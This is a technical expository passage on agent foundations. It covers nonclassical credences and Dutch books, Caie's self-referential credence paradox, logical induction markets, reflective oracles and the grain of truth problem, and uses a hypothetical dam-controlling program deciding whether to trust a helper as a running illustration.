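A second argument for the same conclusion uses accuracy instead of money. We can measure an agent's inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth value, then adding the squares. Without gluts, credences of 0.7 in both A and its negation have an inaccuracy of 0.58 whether A is true or false, while credences of 0.5 in both have an inaccuracy of 0.50. If gluts are possible, 0.5 is no longer better in every case, because when A is a glut the inaccuracy is 0.18 for credences of 0.7 and still 0.50 for credences of 0.5. In *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, Williams generalises this argument and again finds that rational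 credences should be weighted averages of the possible truth-value assignments.

It is less obvious that a credence should fix a price when a ticket can pay half, because one number for A does not determine how likely each of the three payments is. *Nonclassical probability convex hulls and Dutch books* proposes a separate credence for each truth value, and also considers all-or-nothing bets that a sentence has a particular value. Such bets can guarantee a loss for an agent even when ordinary bets can't. Suppose an agent has credence 3/4 that A is true and 1/4 that it is false, but only 1/2 that A ∨ ¬A is true, with the other half on the middle value. The agent prices ordinary tickets on A and on A ∨ ¬A at 75 cents each, and no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. But the agent will also buy a ticket on "A is true" for 75 cents and sell a ticket on "A ∨ ¬A is true" for 50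 cents. The ticket it sells pays whenever the ticket it buys does, so the agent loses at least 25 cents.

An agent that tolerates gluts is safe, then, only against bookmakers who pay out according to its logic. A bookmaker who uses a river gauge to settle bets on whether the town has flooded will pay exactly one of the tickets on "flood" and "no flood". The dam program would need classical credences for statements like these. It could keep its nonclassical credences for sentences such as the liar, on which few people would offer bets.

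### When the credence decides the bet

Some bets are hard even for an agent with classical logic and coherent credences. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "the agent's credence in S is below one half". Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) uses such a sentence to argue that coherence is not always rational.

Let x be the agent's credence in S. A bookmaker who knows x also knows whether S is true. If x is below one half, S is true, so the bookmaker buys a ticket on S from the agent for x dollars, and the agent pays out a dollar. Otherwise S is false, and the bookmaker sells the agent a worthless ticket for x dollars.

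| Credence in S | S is | The bookmaker | The agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | buys | $1.00 |
| 0.3 | true | buys | $0.70 |
| 0.49 | true | buys | $0.51 |
| 0.5 | false | sells | $0.50 |
| 0.7 | false | sells | $0.70 |
| 1 | false | sells | $1.00 |

The agent loses at least 50 cents at any credence. If the bookmaker also trades in ¬S, a coherent agent loses the same amount again, for a total of at least a dollar, because its credence in ¬S is equally wrong. An agent with credence 0.5 in S and 1 in ¬S loses only the 50 cents on S, because its credence in ¬S is exactly right.

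Scoring the credences for accuracy gives the same result. Let y be the credence in ¬S. If x is at least 0.5, the inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)², which has a minimum of 0.25 at x = 0.5 and y = 1. If x is below 0.5, the inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.25. A coherent agent's inaccuracy is at least 0.5, which it reaches at x = y = 0.5. The most accurate credences add up to 1.5, and Caie concludes that a rational agent can be incoherent.

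Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that this way of assessing credences has other consequences that are hard to accept, such as requiring agents to lack introspection, and that these are reasons to reject it. In the example, the agent's credence in S is exactly one half, and S amounts to the claim that this credence is below one half. An introspective agent would know that S is false, but the recommended credences leave the agent half-confident that S is true.

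There may also be no best credence under this assessment. If the threshold in S is 0.7 instead of 0.5, S is true whenever x is below 0.7, and the squared error falls towards 0.09 as x rises towards 0.7. At 0.7, S becomes false and the error jumps to 0.49. Every credence below 0.7 is therefore worse than a slightly higher one that is still below 0.7.

The dispute is over whether to judge a credence partly by its effects on the facts, as we judge actions. If we hold the truth value of S fixed while comparing credences, as the usual accuracy argument does, credences must still be coherent. But then no credence in S looks right to an agent that knows exactly what its credence is, just as with the probabilistic liar sentence λ.

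Neither view stops the bookmaker from winning, but the bookmaker must know the agent's exact credence, because the winning bet at 0.4999 is the opposite of the winning bet at 0.5.

### Prices for unproved sentences

The ordinary Dutch book test is also too strict for an agent that hasn't had time to work everything out. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't, as in the example of the trillionth digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore keeps classical logic and weakens the test. Levine notes that a bounded proof search either finds a proof or fails to, whereas the paper's method assigns something like a probability to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

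The definition has three parts:

- A deductive process reveals theorems over time. On day n it has revealed a finite set Dₙ, such as all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters.
- A market is a computable sequence of price lists. Pₙ(A) is the price on day n of a share in A, which is worth a dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false.
- A trader produces an order each day, which gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The function must be continuous, and the trader must write it down in a time that grows at most polynomially with n.

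Each day we value the trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit, so that it makes unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. A market that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor.

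Suppose a market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process proves the sentence, each new share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never proves. Suppose PA proves A ∨ B but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. After the proof of A ∨ B appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

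Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this single condition. Prices converge, because a trader could otherwise keep buying a sentence at low prices and selling it at high ones. The limiting prices are coherent in the sense that Christiano and colleagues used, with probability 1 for every theorem. The market also learns to price theorems highly before the deductive process proves them. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃, …, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If Pₙ(Aₙ) kept dropping below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents before buying another.

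Suppose the dam program's helper names one act each day, and S can prove each act safe, but the proofs are too long to read. If an efficient program could have generated the same list, the dam program's price on day n for "the nth act is safe" approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. The dam program doesn't need the soundness schema, because it relies on the helper's record of success. But if the helper can find its acts only through enormous searches, there may be no efficient program that generates the list, and the result would not apply.

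A logical inductor also acquires some trust in its own axioms. For any computable function f, its price for "PA yields no contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows. But its price for "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, since PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such a market. It has three components, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

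1. MarketMaker defeats any one trader, given that trader's order for the day. It starts from a rule for adjusting prices: add to each price the number of shares that the trader would buy at that price, subtract the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Because the order is a continuous function of prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some price list stays unchanged under this rule. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit.
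2. MarketMaker cannot in general calculate that list exactly. It searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader makes at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days the trader makes less than a dollar.
3. Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that its losses never exceed a chosen budget.
4. TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into one. A program can list them, and the kth starts trading on day k. The firm includes a copy of trader k for every whole-dollar budget b, and multiplies that copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The copies' combined losses then never exceed two dollars.

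The algorithm's MarketMaker sets prices that keep TradingFirm's profits below a dollar. If some efficient trader exploited the market, TradingFirm would too, because its small share of that trader's unlimited profits would eventually outweigh the two dollars at most that it could lose on other traders. Since TradingFirm's profits are capped, no efficient trader exploits the market.

### The liar's price

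Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Whatever the prices, Caie's bookmaker would make at least 50 cents a day by buying a share when the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. MarketMaker's rule moves every price below 50 cents up to a dollar and every other price down to 0, so it leaves no price unchanged.

The definition excludes this bookmaker because its order jumps at 50 cents. A permitted trader might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily between those prices.

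| Price of χₙ | χₙ is | Caie's bookmaker gains | The continuous trader gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | true | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| $0.495 | true | $0.505 | about $0.25 |
| $0.4999 | true | $0.5001 | about $0.005 |
| $0.50 | false | $0.50 | nothing |
| $0.505 | false | $0.505 | about $0.25 |

Each share still yields about 50 cents near the threshold, but the continuous trader holds hardly any shares there. A trader can make its order steeper each day, but the market then sets the price even closer to the threshold. By the paradox resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of χₙ on day n approaches the threshold as n grows, for any rational threshold between 0 and 1.

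The prices are also statistically reasonable. If the threshold is 80 cents, the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ keeps returning close to 80%, and no efficient trader can find a bias to exploit. But a bookmaker who could act on the exact price would profit. Over a period in which 80% of the sentences were true, the bookmaker would make about 20 cents on each true sentence and 80 cents on each false one, an average of 32 cents a day.

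Whether this counts as a solution depends on how fair the restriction on traders is. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as meaning that traders can see prices only to finite precision, and argue that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs something like this restriction. It is a reasonable model of a bookmaker who has to estimate the agent's credences from its behaviour, but less reasonable for one who has a copy of the agent's code and enough time to run it.

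### Introspection and self-trust

The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues described a fixed assignment that no program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a comparable theorem about prices that a program does compute, day by day. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can generate, and let aₙ and bₙ be bounds that an efficient trader could calculate from the prices so far. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

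- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between aₙ and bₙ, and more than δₙ away from both, the price on day n of "aₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies outside that range by at least δₙ, the price of the same sentence is below εₙ.

The theorem gives no guarantee when Pₙ(Aₙ) is within δₙ of a bound, which is where the liar's price eventually settles. It also covers sequences of sentences rather than single sentences, so the market's estimate of its own price for a particular sentence on a given day may be badly wrong.

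Self-trust concerns later prices. Suppose f(n) is a day after n, and that f isn't too hard to compute. The price of Aₙ today approaches the price that the market expects Aₙ to have on day f(n), so the agent never goes on thinking that a sentence is unlikely while expecting to find it likely later. A stronger theorem says roughly that, given that the later price will be above p, the probability of Aₙ today is at least p. To state it exactly, let Iₙ be 0 if the later price is at most pₙ and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, rising in a straight line in between. Then

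Eₙ(Aₙ × Iₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ), with an error that shrinks to 0.

Here Eₙ is the expected value on day n, and Aₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.

Iₙ must rise gradually. Let Aₙ be "the price of Aₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If we use a sharp cutoff and condition on that price being 50 cents or more, Aₙ is false, and the agent should not defer to its later self. Van Fraassen's principle of exact deference led to a contradiction for a similar reason. When Iₙ rises gradually, a price just above 50 cents makes it close to 0, so the paradoxical cases carry little weight. If the agent learns only that the later price will be very close to 50 cents, it still gives Aₙ a probability of about one half.

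This is the closest logical induction comes to removing the Löbian obstacle. If the dam program's helper is a copy of the program running the same algorithm for longer, the helper's prices are the program's own later prices, so the program can learn to defer to them without checking the helper's reasoning. But the theorem applies to a long series of gates and doesn't guarantee anything about the one the program has to open tonight.

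### What the market leaves unprotected

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. The criterion therefore allows absurd prices for the first trillion days. There is also no general way to compute when the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence A and any margin, a day after which A's price stays within that margin of 1 if A is a theorem of PA. We could then decide whether A is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for every margin, whether the price is ever outside it after the calculated day. One of these searches must succeed, because the price of a non-theorem settles below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

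The algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it adds another trader, checks orders against every relevant assignment of truth values, and searches for prices by trying lists of fractions one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare them to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and cannot be run on any computer. They hope practical methods will borrow from the design of logical inductors, just as methods that combine many predictors resemble Solomonoff's.

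The market is protected only against opponents who work in polynomial time. Consider digits of π at positions that grow so quickly with n that the market cannot calculate them in time. If they show no pattern that a reasoner with the market's running time could find, the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 10 cents. An opponent with a much faster computer can buy only the winning shares and make about 90 cents on each. A designer can admit more powerful traders, but the market then takes longer to run.

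A trader can cause a less obvious loss without a fast computer. The price of "PA is inconsistent" settles above 0, so a trader can sell the agent one share in it every day, and if PA is consistent, the agent never gets any of that money back. This isn't exploitation under the definition, because the deductive process never rules out the worlds in which PA is inconsistent, and in those worlds the trader's debts grow without limit. An agent that buys these shares is in much the same position as the earlier tiling agents that would pay for a ticket on a contradiction in ZFC.

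This loss arises because the market violates the Gaifman condition. Its probability for each finite case of PA's consistency approaches 1, but its probability for the general statement does not. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method that is coherent in the limit can satisfy the condition. They also cite a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that rules out even weaker combinations of properties. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further limits on computable inductive logics.

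Logical induction also has no theory of action. The algorithm can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, and it is unclear how an agent should use its prices to choose. To estimate the chance that the town is safe if it opens the gate, the dam program might divide the price of "the gate opens and the town is safe" by the price of "the gate opens". As with infinitesimal probabilities, this ratio can be badly wrong for an action that the program reliably avoids, and the error then keeps the program from trying that action. Traders have almost nothing to gain by correcting the ratio, because both prices approach 0 and both shares turn out worthless.

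Some recent work on agents that predict one another uses oracles instead of a market. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs "reflective universal inductors" for learning among several agents. Each inductor's predictions depend on an oracle, whose answers must match what the inductor would predict. The existence proof uses a fixed point of the oracle and the inductor together, much as MarketMaker searches for prices that the resulting trades would leave unchanged. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applies this kind of oracle to Solomonoff's predictor.

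## Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced reflective oracles to explain how a perfect reasoner could predict a world that contains other perfect reasoners. The oracles give agents correct answers about one another from the first step, whereas the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to statements about itself become reliable only in the long run. However, no program can compute a reflective oracle, while a logical inductor can run on a computer.

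Matching pennies shows why this is hard. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time and memory, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, both run forever, because every simulation contains another one. They couldn't predict each other perfectly by any other method either, because whichever player was going to lose would foresee it and switch.

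In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers no program could calculate. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether an ordinary program will ever stop. It doesn't help the two players, because its answers cover only ordinary programs, and a player that uses the oracle is no longer one.

### Questions about programs that use the oracle

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

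- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any bias.

Each call gets a fresh random choice, so a program that repeats a query may get a different answer.

The third rule handles the program version of the liar paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes.

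| If r is | M outputs 1 with probability | So r must be |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | above 1/2 | 1 |
| above 1/2 | below 1/2 | 0 |
| exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/2 | any value from 0 to 1 |

Only the last row is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query yes or no with equal probability, and M outputs each value half the time. If the query's threshold is 0.3 instead, M outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7.

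The probabilistic liar λ also had the value one half under the reflection principle from which these oracles derive, but that value represented an agent's uncertainty and required infinitesimal errors. For M, one half is the frequency of output 1, so a thousand runs would produce about five hundred 1s.

The full definition also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. Then there must be a number q between 0.2 and 0.5 such that the oracle answers yes for every threshold below q and no for every threshold above it. The oracle treats M as if it always halted, and divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs. A program can locate q by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, the search converges to q even if one of these thresholds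 equals q and gets a random answer.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's proof describes an oracle by two tables. One gives the probability of a yes for each query. The other gives the probability that each program outputs 1, counting a half-finished computation as a program of its own. A guess at both tables determines which revised tables are acceptable:

1. If the guessed probability for M is above p, the revised answer to the query about M and p is yes. If it is below p, the revised answer is no. If it equals p, any answer is acceptable.
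2. The revised probability for M depends on M's next step. If M halts, the probability is 1 or 0, according to its output. If M tosses a coin, it is the average of the guessed probabilities for the two continuations. If M calls the oracle, it is the average weighted by the guessed answer.

A pair of tables that is an acceptable revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. Such a pair exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which was also used to prove that the coherent probabilities of Christiano and colleagues exist. The required answer changes from no to yes as the probability for M rises past p. At exactly p, the oracle may answer randomly, with any probability of yes from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires.

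### Asking instead of simulating

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs only one query to choose the better one. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer writes a program E that simulates the world under each action and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

E outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this is the case, and performs action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, but either action will do. The agent never runs E, so there is no endless chain of simulations, even if the world in E contains other agents that ask about this one.

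In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let heads be action 1. The first player wins with probability b by playing heads and 1 − b by playing tails, so its E outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2, which is b. It therefore plays heads if b is above one half and tails if b is below. Likewise, the second player plays heads if a is below one half and tails if a is above. If b were above one half, a would be 1, which would make b 0, a contradiction. Assuming b is below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. So b is one half, and a must be too, since otherwise b would be 0 or 1. Together, the two players behave like the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

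These probabilities are the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any finite game between such agents, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries correctly. They also prove that every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

Conversely, any method of finding equilibria can answer a limited set of queries without an oracle. The queries must be about a finite set of programs that ask only about one another and make at most B calls each. Fallenstein and colleagues turn n such queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria supply valid answers. Each query has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 is the probability that the answer is yes. Additional players copy that probability so that a program that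 repeats a query gets independent answers.

Agents of this kind are hard to exploit at matching pennies. An opponent with the agent's source code and the same oracle can learn that the agent plays heads half the time, but can't predict the oracle's next random answer. Caie's bookmaker profited from knowing an agent's exact credence, but this opponent would have to see the random bits to profit.

The dam program could use the same method to decide whether to hand its gates to the helper for a month. It would query the oracle about a program E that compares the month under the helper with the month under its own control. The answer is correct even if the helper uses the same oracle and is just as capable. The dam program doesn't need the soundness schema, because it never has to infer that something is true because the helper has proved it.

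### How far beyond computation

The fixed-point argument doesn't show how to find an oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all queries and builds partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The algorithm runs the programs in those queries for k steps, stopping any program that makes a query outside the first k. It rejects the partial oracle if its answers already conflict with what the programs do. Otherwise, the algorithm extends the partial oracle to one more query and refines the earlier answers slightly. If it rejects every extension, it backtracks.

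Rounding off a reflective oracle gives partial oracles that survive at every stage, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the algorithm backtracks to it only finitely often, and its answers eventually settle. At stage 10, however, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible values, which makes more than 10³⁰ partial oracles.

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any query. Let M be a program that calculates this for the query whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if yes is likelier and 1 if no is likelier. M never calls the oracle, so it is deterministic and outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. The oracle's answer is therefore certain, and an estimate to within one third is enough to identify it. But M's output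 makes that answer wrong, which is a contradiction. The earlier program avoided this contradiction only because a call to the oracle returns a random yes or no, not the probability of yes.

Leike and colleagues prove that no method for deciding whether programs halt works with every reflective oracle. For example, we could ask the oracle about a version of a program that outputs 1 when it halts. If the program halts, the oracle must answer yes. If it runs forever, the oracle may answer either way, so we can't conclude from a yes that the program halts. Other methods fail because a program with a halting oracle could calculate the answers of any limit-computable device to any required precision. If a limit-computable reflective oracle could decide halting, programs that used it could therefore calculate its biases and contradict it, as M did.

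Some other reflective oracles are not limit computable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that an oracle may assign any q to a program that never halts. The digits of that q could encode the answers to the halting problem, and a program written to look there could read them off.

### The grain of truth problem

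In a single game, the agents know whom they are playing from the agents' source code. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn whom they are playing. Each starts with probabilities for the others' possible strategies, updates them after every round and plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in an infinitely repeated game, play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which roughly means that they give the others' actual strategies positive probability.

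Since the other players are also playing best responses to their beliefs, the condition requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer has this property. Larger classes usually lack it because a player that considers every strategy in the class has to be more powerful than all of them. The Löbian obstacle similarly limits proof-based agents to trusting weaker reasoners.

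AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, weighs every computable environment by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this "a pretty fundamental flaw", since real environments do contain systems as powerful as the agent.

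Leike and colleagues solve the problem by using the class of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every ordinary computable strategy and also the best responses.

First, the class contains a strategy that can represent a player's beliefs about all the other players. For each member of the class, this strategy gives every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. To calculate its next probabilities, the strategy's program has to divide by the probability it gave to the history so far. It can do this without running itself, by obtaining its own source code and querying the oracle about it.

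Second, a program can use the oracle to pick a best response. The program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but if two actions are exactly equal in value, it could keep calculating forever without settling on one. A single query of the kind used in matching pennies always returns an answer, and in a tie either answer is correct.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class was possible. John Nachbar showed that a class cannot have several natural properties at once. One of them is that for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomising strategy would make with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, in round t, works out what the tth program on a list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere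 on the list, and in that round this strategy has probability 0 of making the same move.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young also objected that if we change the payoffs of matching pennies by tiny random amounts, the two actions will almost never be exactly equal in value. Rational players would have no reason to randomise, so they couldn't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and its payoffs must be computable, so arbitrary random changes can't occur. They add that how the oracle treats programs that never halt affects the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. The reply is correct, but it shows how much the solution relies on exact ties, which finite approximations can't detect.

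### Learning in known and unknown games

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to the new class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, found that the paper had not stated or proved this correctly, and they supply the proof. If all players know the rules of a computable repeated game and play best responses to beliefs about the class, their behaviour eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads or tails at random with nearly equal probability, without being told to randomise.

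When players don't know the rules, each may choose the best response given its beliefs and still miss a better strategy. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its strategy. But each may have started with a strong belief that any departure from its routine leads to a reward of zero forever. Neither will take that risk as long as its routine earns something, so neither finds out that the belief is false.

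Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then draws again. This makes the player explore enough to correct its mistakes. In any computable game, if all players use this method, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1, even if they begin without knowing that other players exist. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit computable. The guarantee covers only the situations the players reach, since they can't learn what would have happened elsewhere.

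Wyeth and colleagues also apply the class to Self-AIXI, an agent that other researchers proposed in 2023. AIXI plans by working through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions, much as it predicts its environment, and chooses the next action that looks best given those predictions. The 2023 proposal assumed that the agent's true strategy was among its hypotheses about itself, but gave no class of strategies for which this holds. The oracle class satisfies this assumption, so an agent can learn about its own later behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues say there are still gaps in the argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI.

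### A predictor that can copy itself

Solomonoff's predictor has the same limitation as AIXI, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* explains why deterministic oracles don't remove it. Giving the predictor such an oracle enlarges the set of hypotheses it must consider, and the best predictor for the larger set again can't be computed with that oracle. The same thing happens with a stronger deterministic oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the hypotheses it considers.

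This helps with patterns that cover only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Someone who knows the ordinary Solomonoff predictor's probabilities can choose the odd bits so that it never becomes confident about the even ones. The reflective predictor always learns the rule. We can show this by comparing it with a second predictor that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the reflective predictor on the odd ones. The second predictor is in the class, so its total advantage over the reflective predictor is bounded. The two agree on the odd bits, so the whole advantage comes from the even ones, and the reflective predictor's errors on those bits must shrink to zero.

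*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how the same failure can affect an agent. It studies a version of AIXI that applies Solomonoff's method to its own actions as well as its observations. In an environment that returns each action as the reward, some sequences of actions prevent the agent's predictions from converging to the truth. Nobody knows whether the agent would choose such a sequence. A standard correction to the ordinary predictor also solves this deterministic case. The reflective predictor learns rules that involve chance as well, but it is an open question whether the corrected predictor does.

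The reflective predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of 1s among those bits approaches that range and stays close to it, provided we give less weight to predictions near the ends of the range. In general, the corresponding proportions for a logical inductor are only guaranteed to keep returning close to the right value. They settle there if the inductor learns the outcomes soon enough, as a sequence predictor does, because it sees each bit before predicting the next.

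### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that every agent uses the same oracle. Suppose two programs control the gates to a northern and a southern channel, and a town avoids flooding only if both choose the same channel. Each program chooses north if the probability that the other chooses north is above one half, and south if it is below. With a shared reflective oracle, both may choose north, both may choose south, or each may choose at random with equal probability. If one program's oracle favours north and the other's favours south, each program assigns a high probability to a match, but they choose different channels and the town floods.

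The oracle thus determines in advance which equilibrium the agents play, a problem game theorists have studied for decades. In *Topological truth predicates*, an early version of the idea, Fallenstein (2014) agreed with a commenter that this question "gets outsourced to the oracle". Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle, but suggest it may suit members of one culture or the parts of a single mind.

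The assumption is most natural for an agent and its successors, since a designer can give them all the same device. But the designer can build only an approximation of the oracle. If the dam program and its helper both run the search of Leike and colleagues, and the helper has run it for longer, the helper may have discarded the partial oracle that the dam program still uses. Neither program can determine whether its current answers are final. No general formula can give the waiting time needed for each level of accuracy, because a program could use that formula to compute the oracle.

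Even so, Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. A program can approximate it by successive guesses, whereas choosing AIXI's exact actions may be harder. Its main limitation, which they consider serious, is that it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the agent would treat improvements to its own code.

### Procrastination with an oracle

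A line of agents that share a reflective oracle may still leave the button unpressed. Let Later(n) be a program that outputs 1 if agent n presses the button, and otherwise uses the oracle to produce an output with the same probabilities as Later(n + 1). Agent n asks the oracle whether Later(n + 1) outputs 1 with a probability above 1, and presses if the answer is no. No probability exceeds 1, but the oracle must answer no only if the probability is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the oracle may answer either way.

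Suppose Later(n) outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then Later(n + 1) does too, because it outputs 1 no more often than Later(n). The oracle therefore answers no, agent n presses, and Later(n) is certain to output 1, which contradicts the assumption. So every Later(n) outputs 1 with certainty. Each agent's query then falls exactly on the threshold, so the oracle may answer yes to all of them, in which case nobody presses.

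The oracle is right about every program, since each Later(n) outputs 1. But these outputs don't depend on whether anyone presses the button, because each program takes its answer from the next in an endless chain. Another reflective oracle would answer no every time, and the first agent would press the button at once. Deadlines and discounting help here, as they do for proof-based agents, because they keep the query from falling on the threshold.

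### What happens to truth and logic

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it can't decide every mathematical truth. Consider a program that searches for a proof or a refutation of a sentence A in PA, and outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a refutation. When asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability above one half, the oracle must answer yes if PA proves A and no if PA refutes A. No ordinary program can give the required answer for every such sentence. But PA neither proves nor refutes Goodstein's theorem, so if A is that theorem, the search never ends. The oracle may then answer either way, and nothing distinguishes an arbitrary answer from a correct one. The dam program can ask whether the river will overflow in a simulation of the next century, but it may get an arbitrary answer if it asks whether the river will ever overflow.

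Fallenstein's 2014 version could answer far more, since it took sentences of set theory as queries. Given two sentences that can't both be true, the device indicated which one was true, and it could return anything if neither was. For sentences that don't mention the device, this amounts to a full truth predicate. Sentences that do mention it can be used in a query only if their truth would survive any small enough change in the device's probabilities. "The device gives this sentence a value below one half" meets that condition, but its negation does not, because a value of exactly one half could drop slightly. The pair is therefore not a permitted query, and Tarski's theorem causes no contradiction. But a device that settles every sentence of arithmetic can't be limit computable, meaning that no program can compute its answers as the limit of successive guesses. Restricting queries to the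 outputs of programs makes some reflective oracles limit computable.

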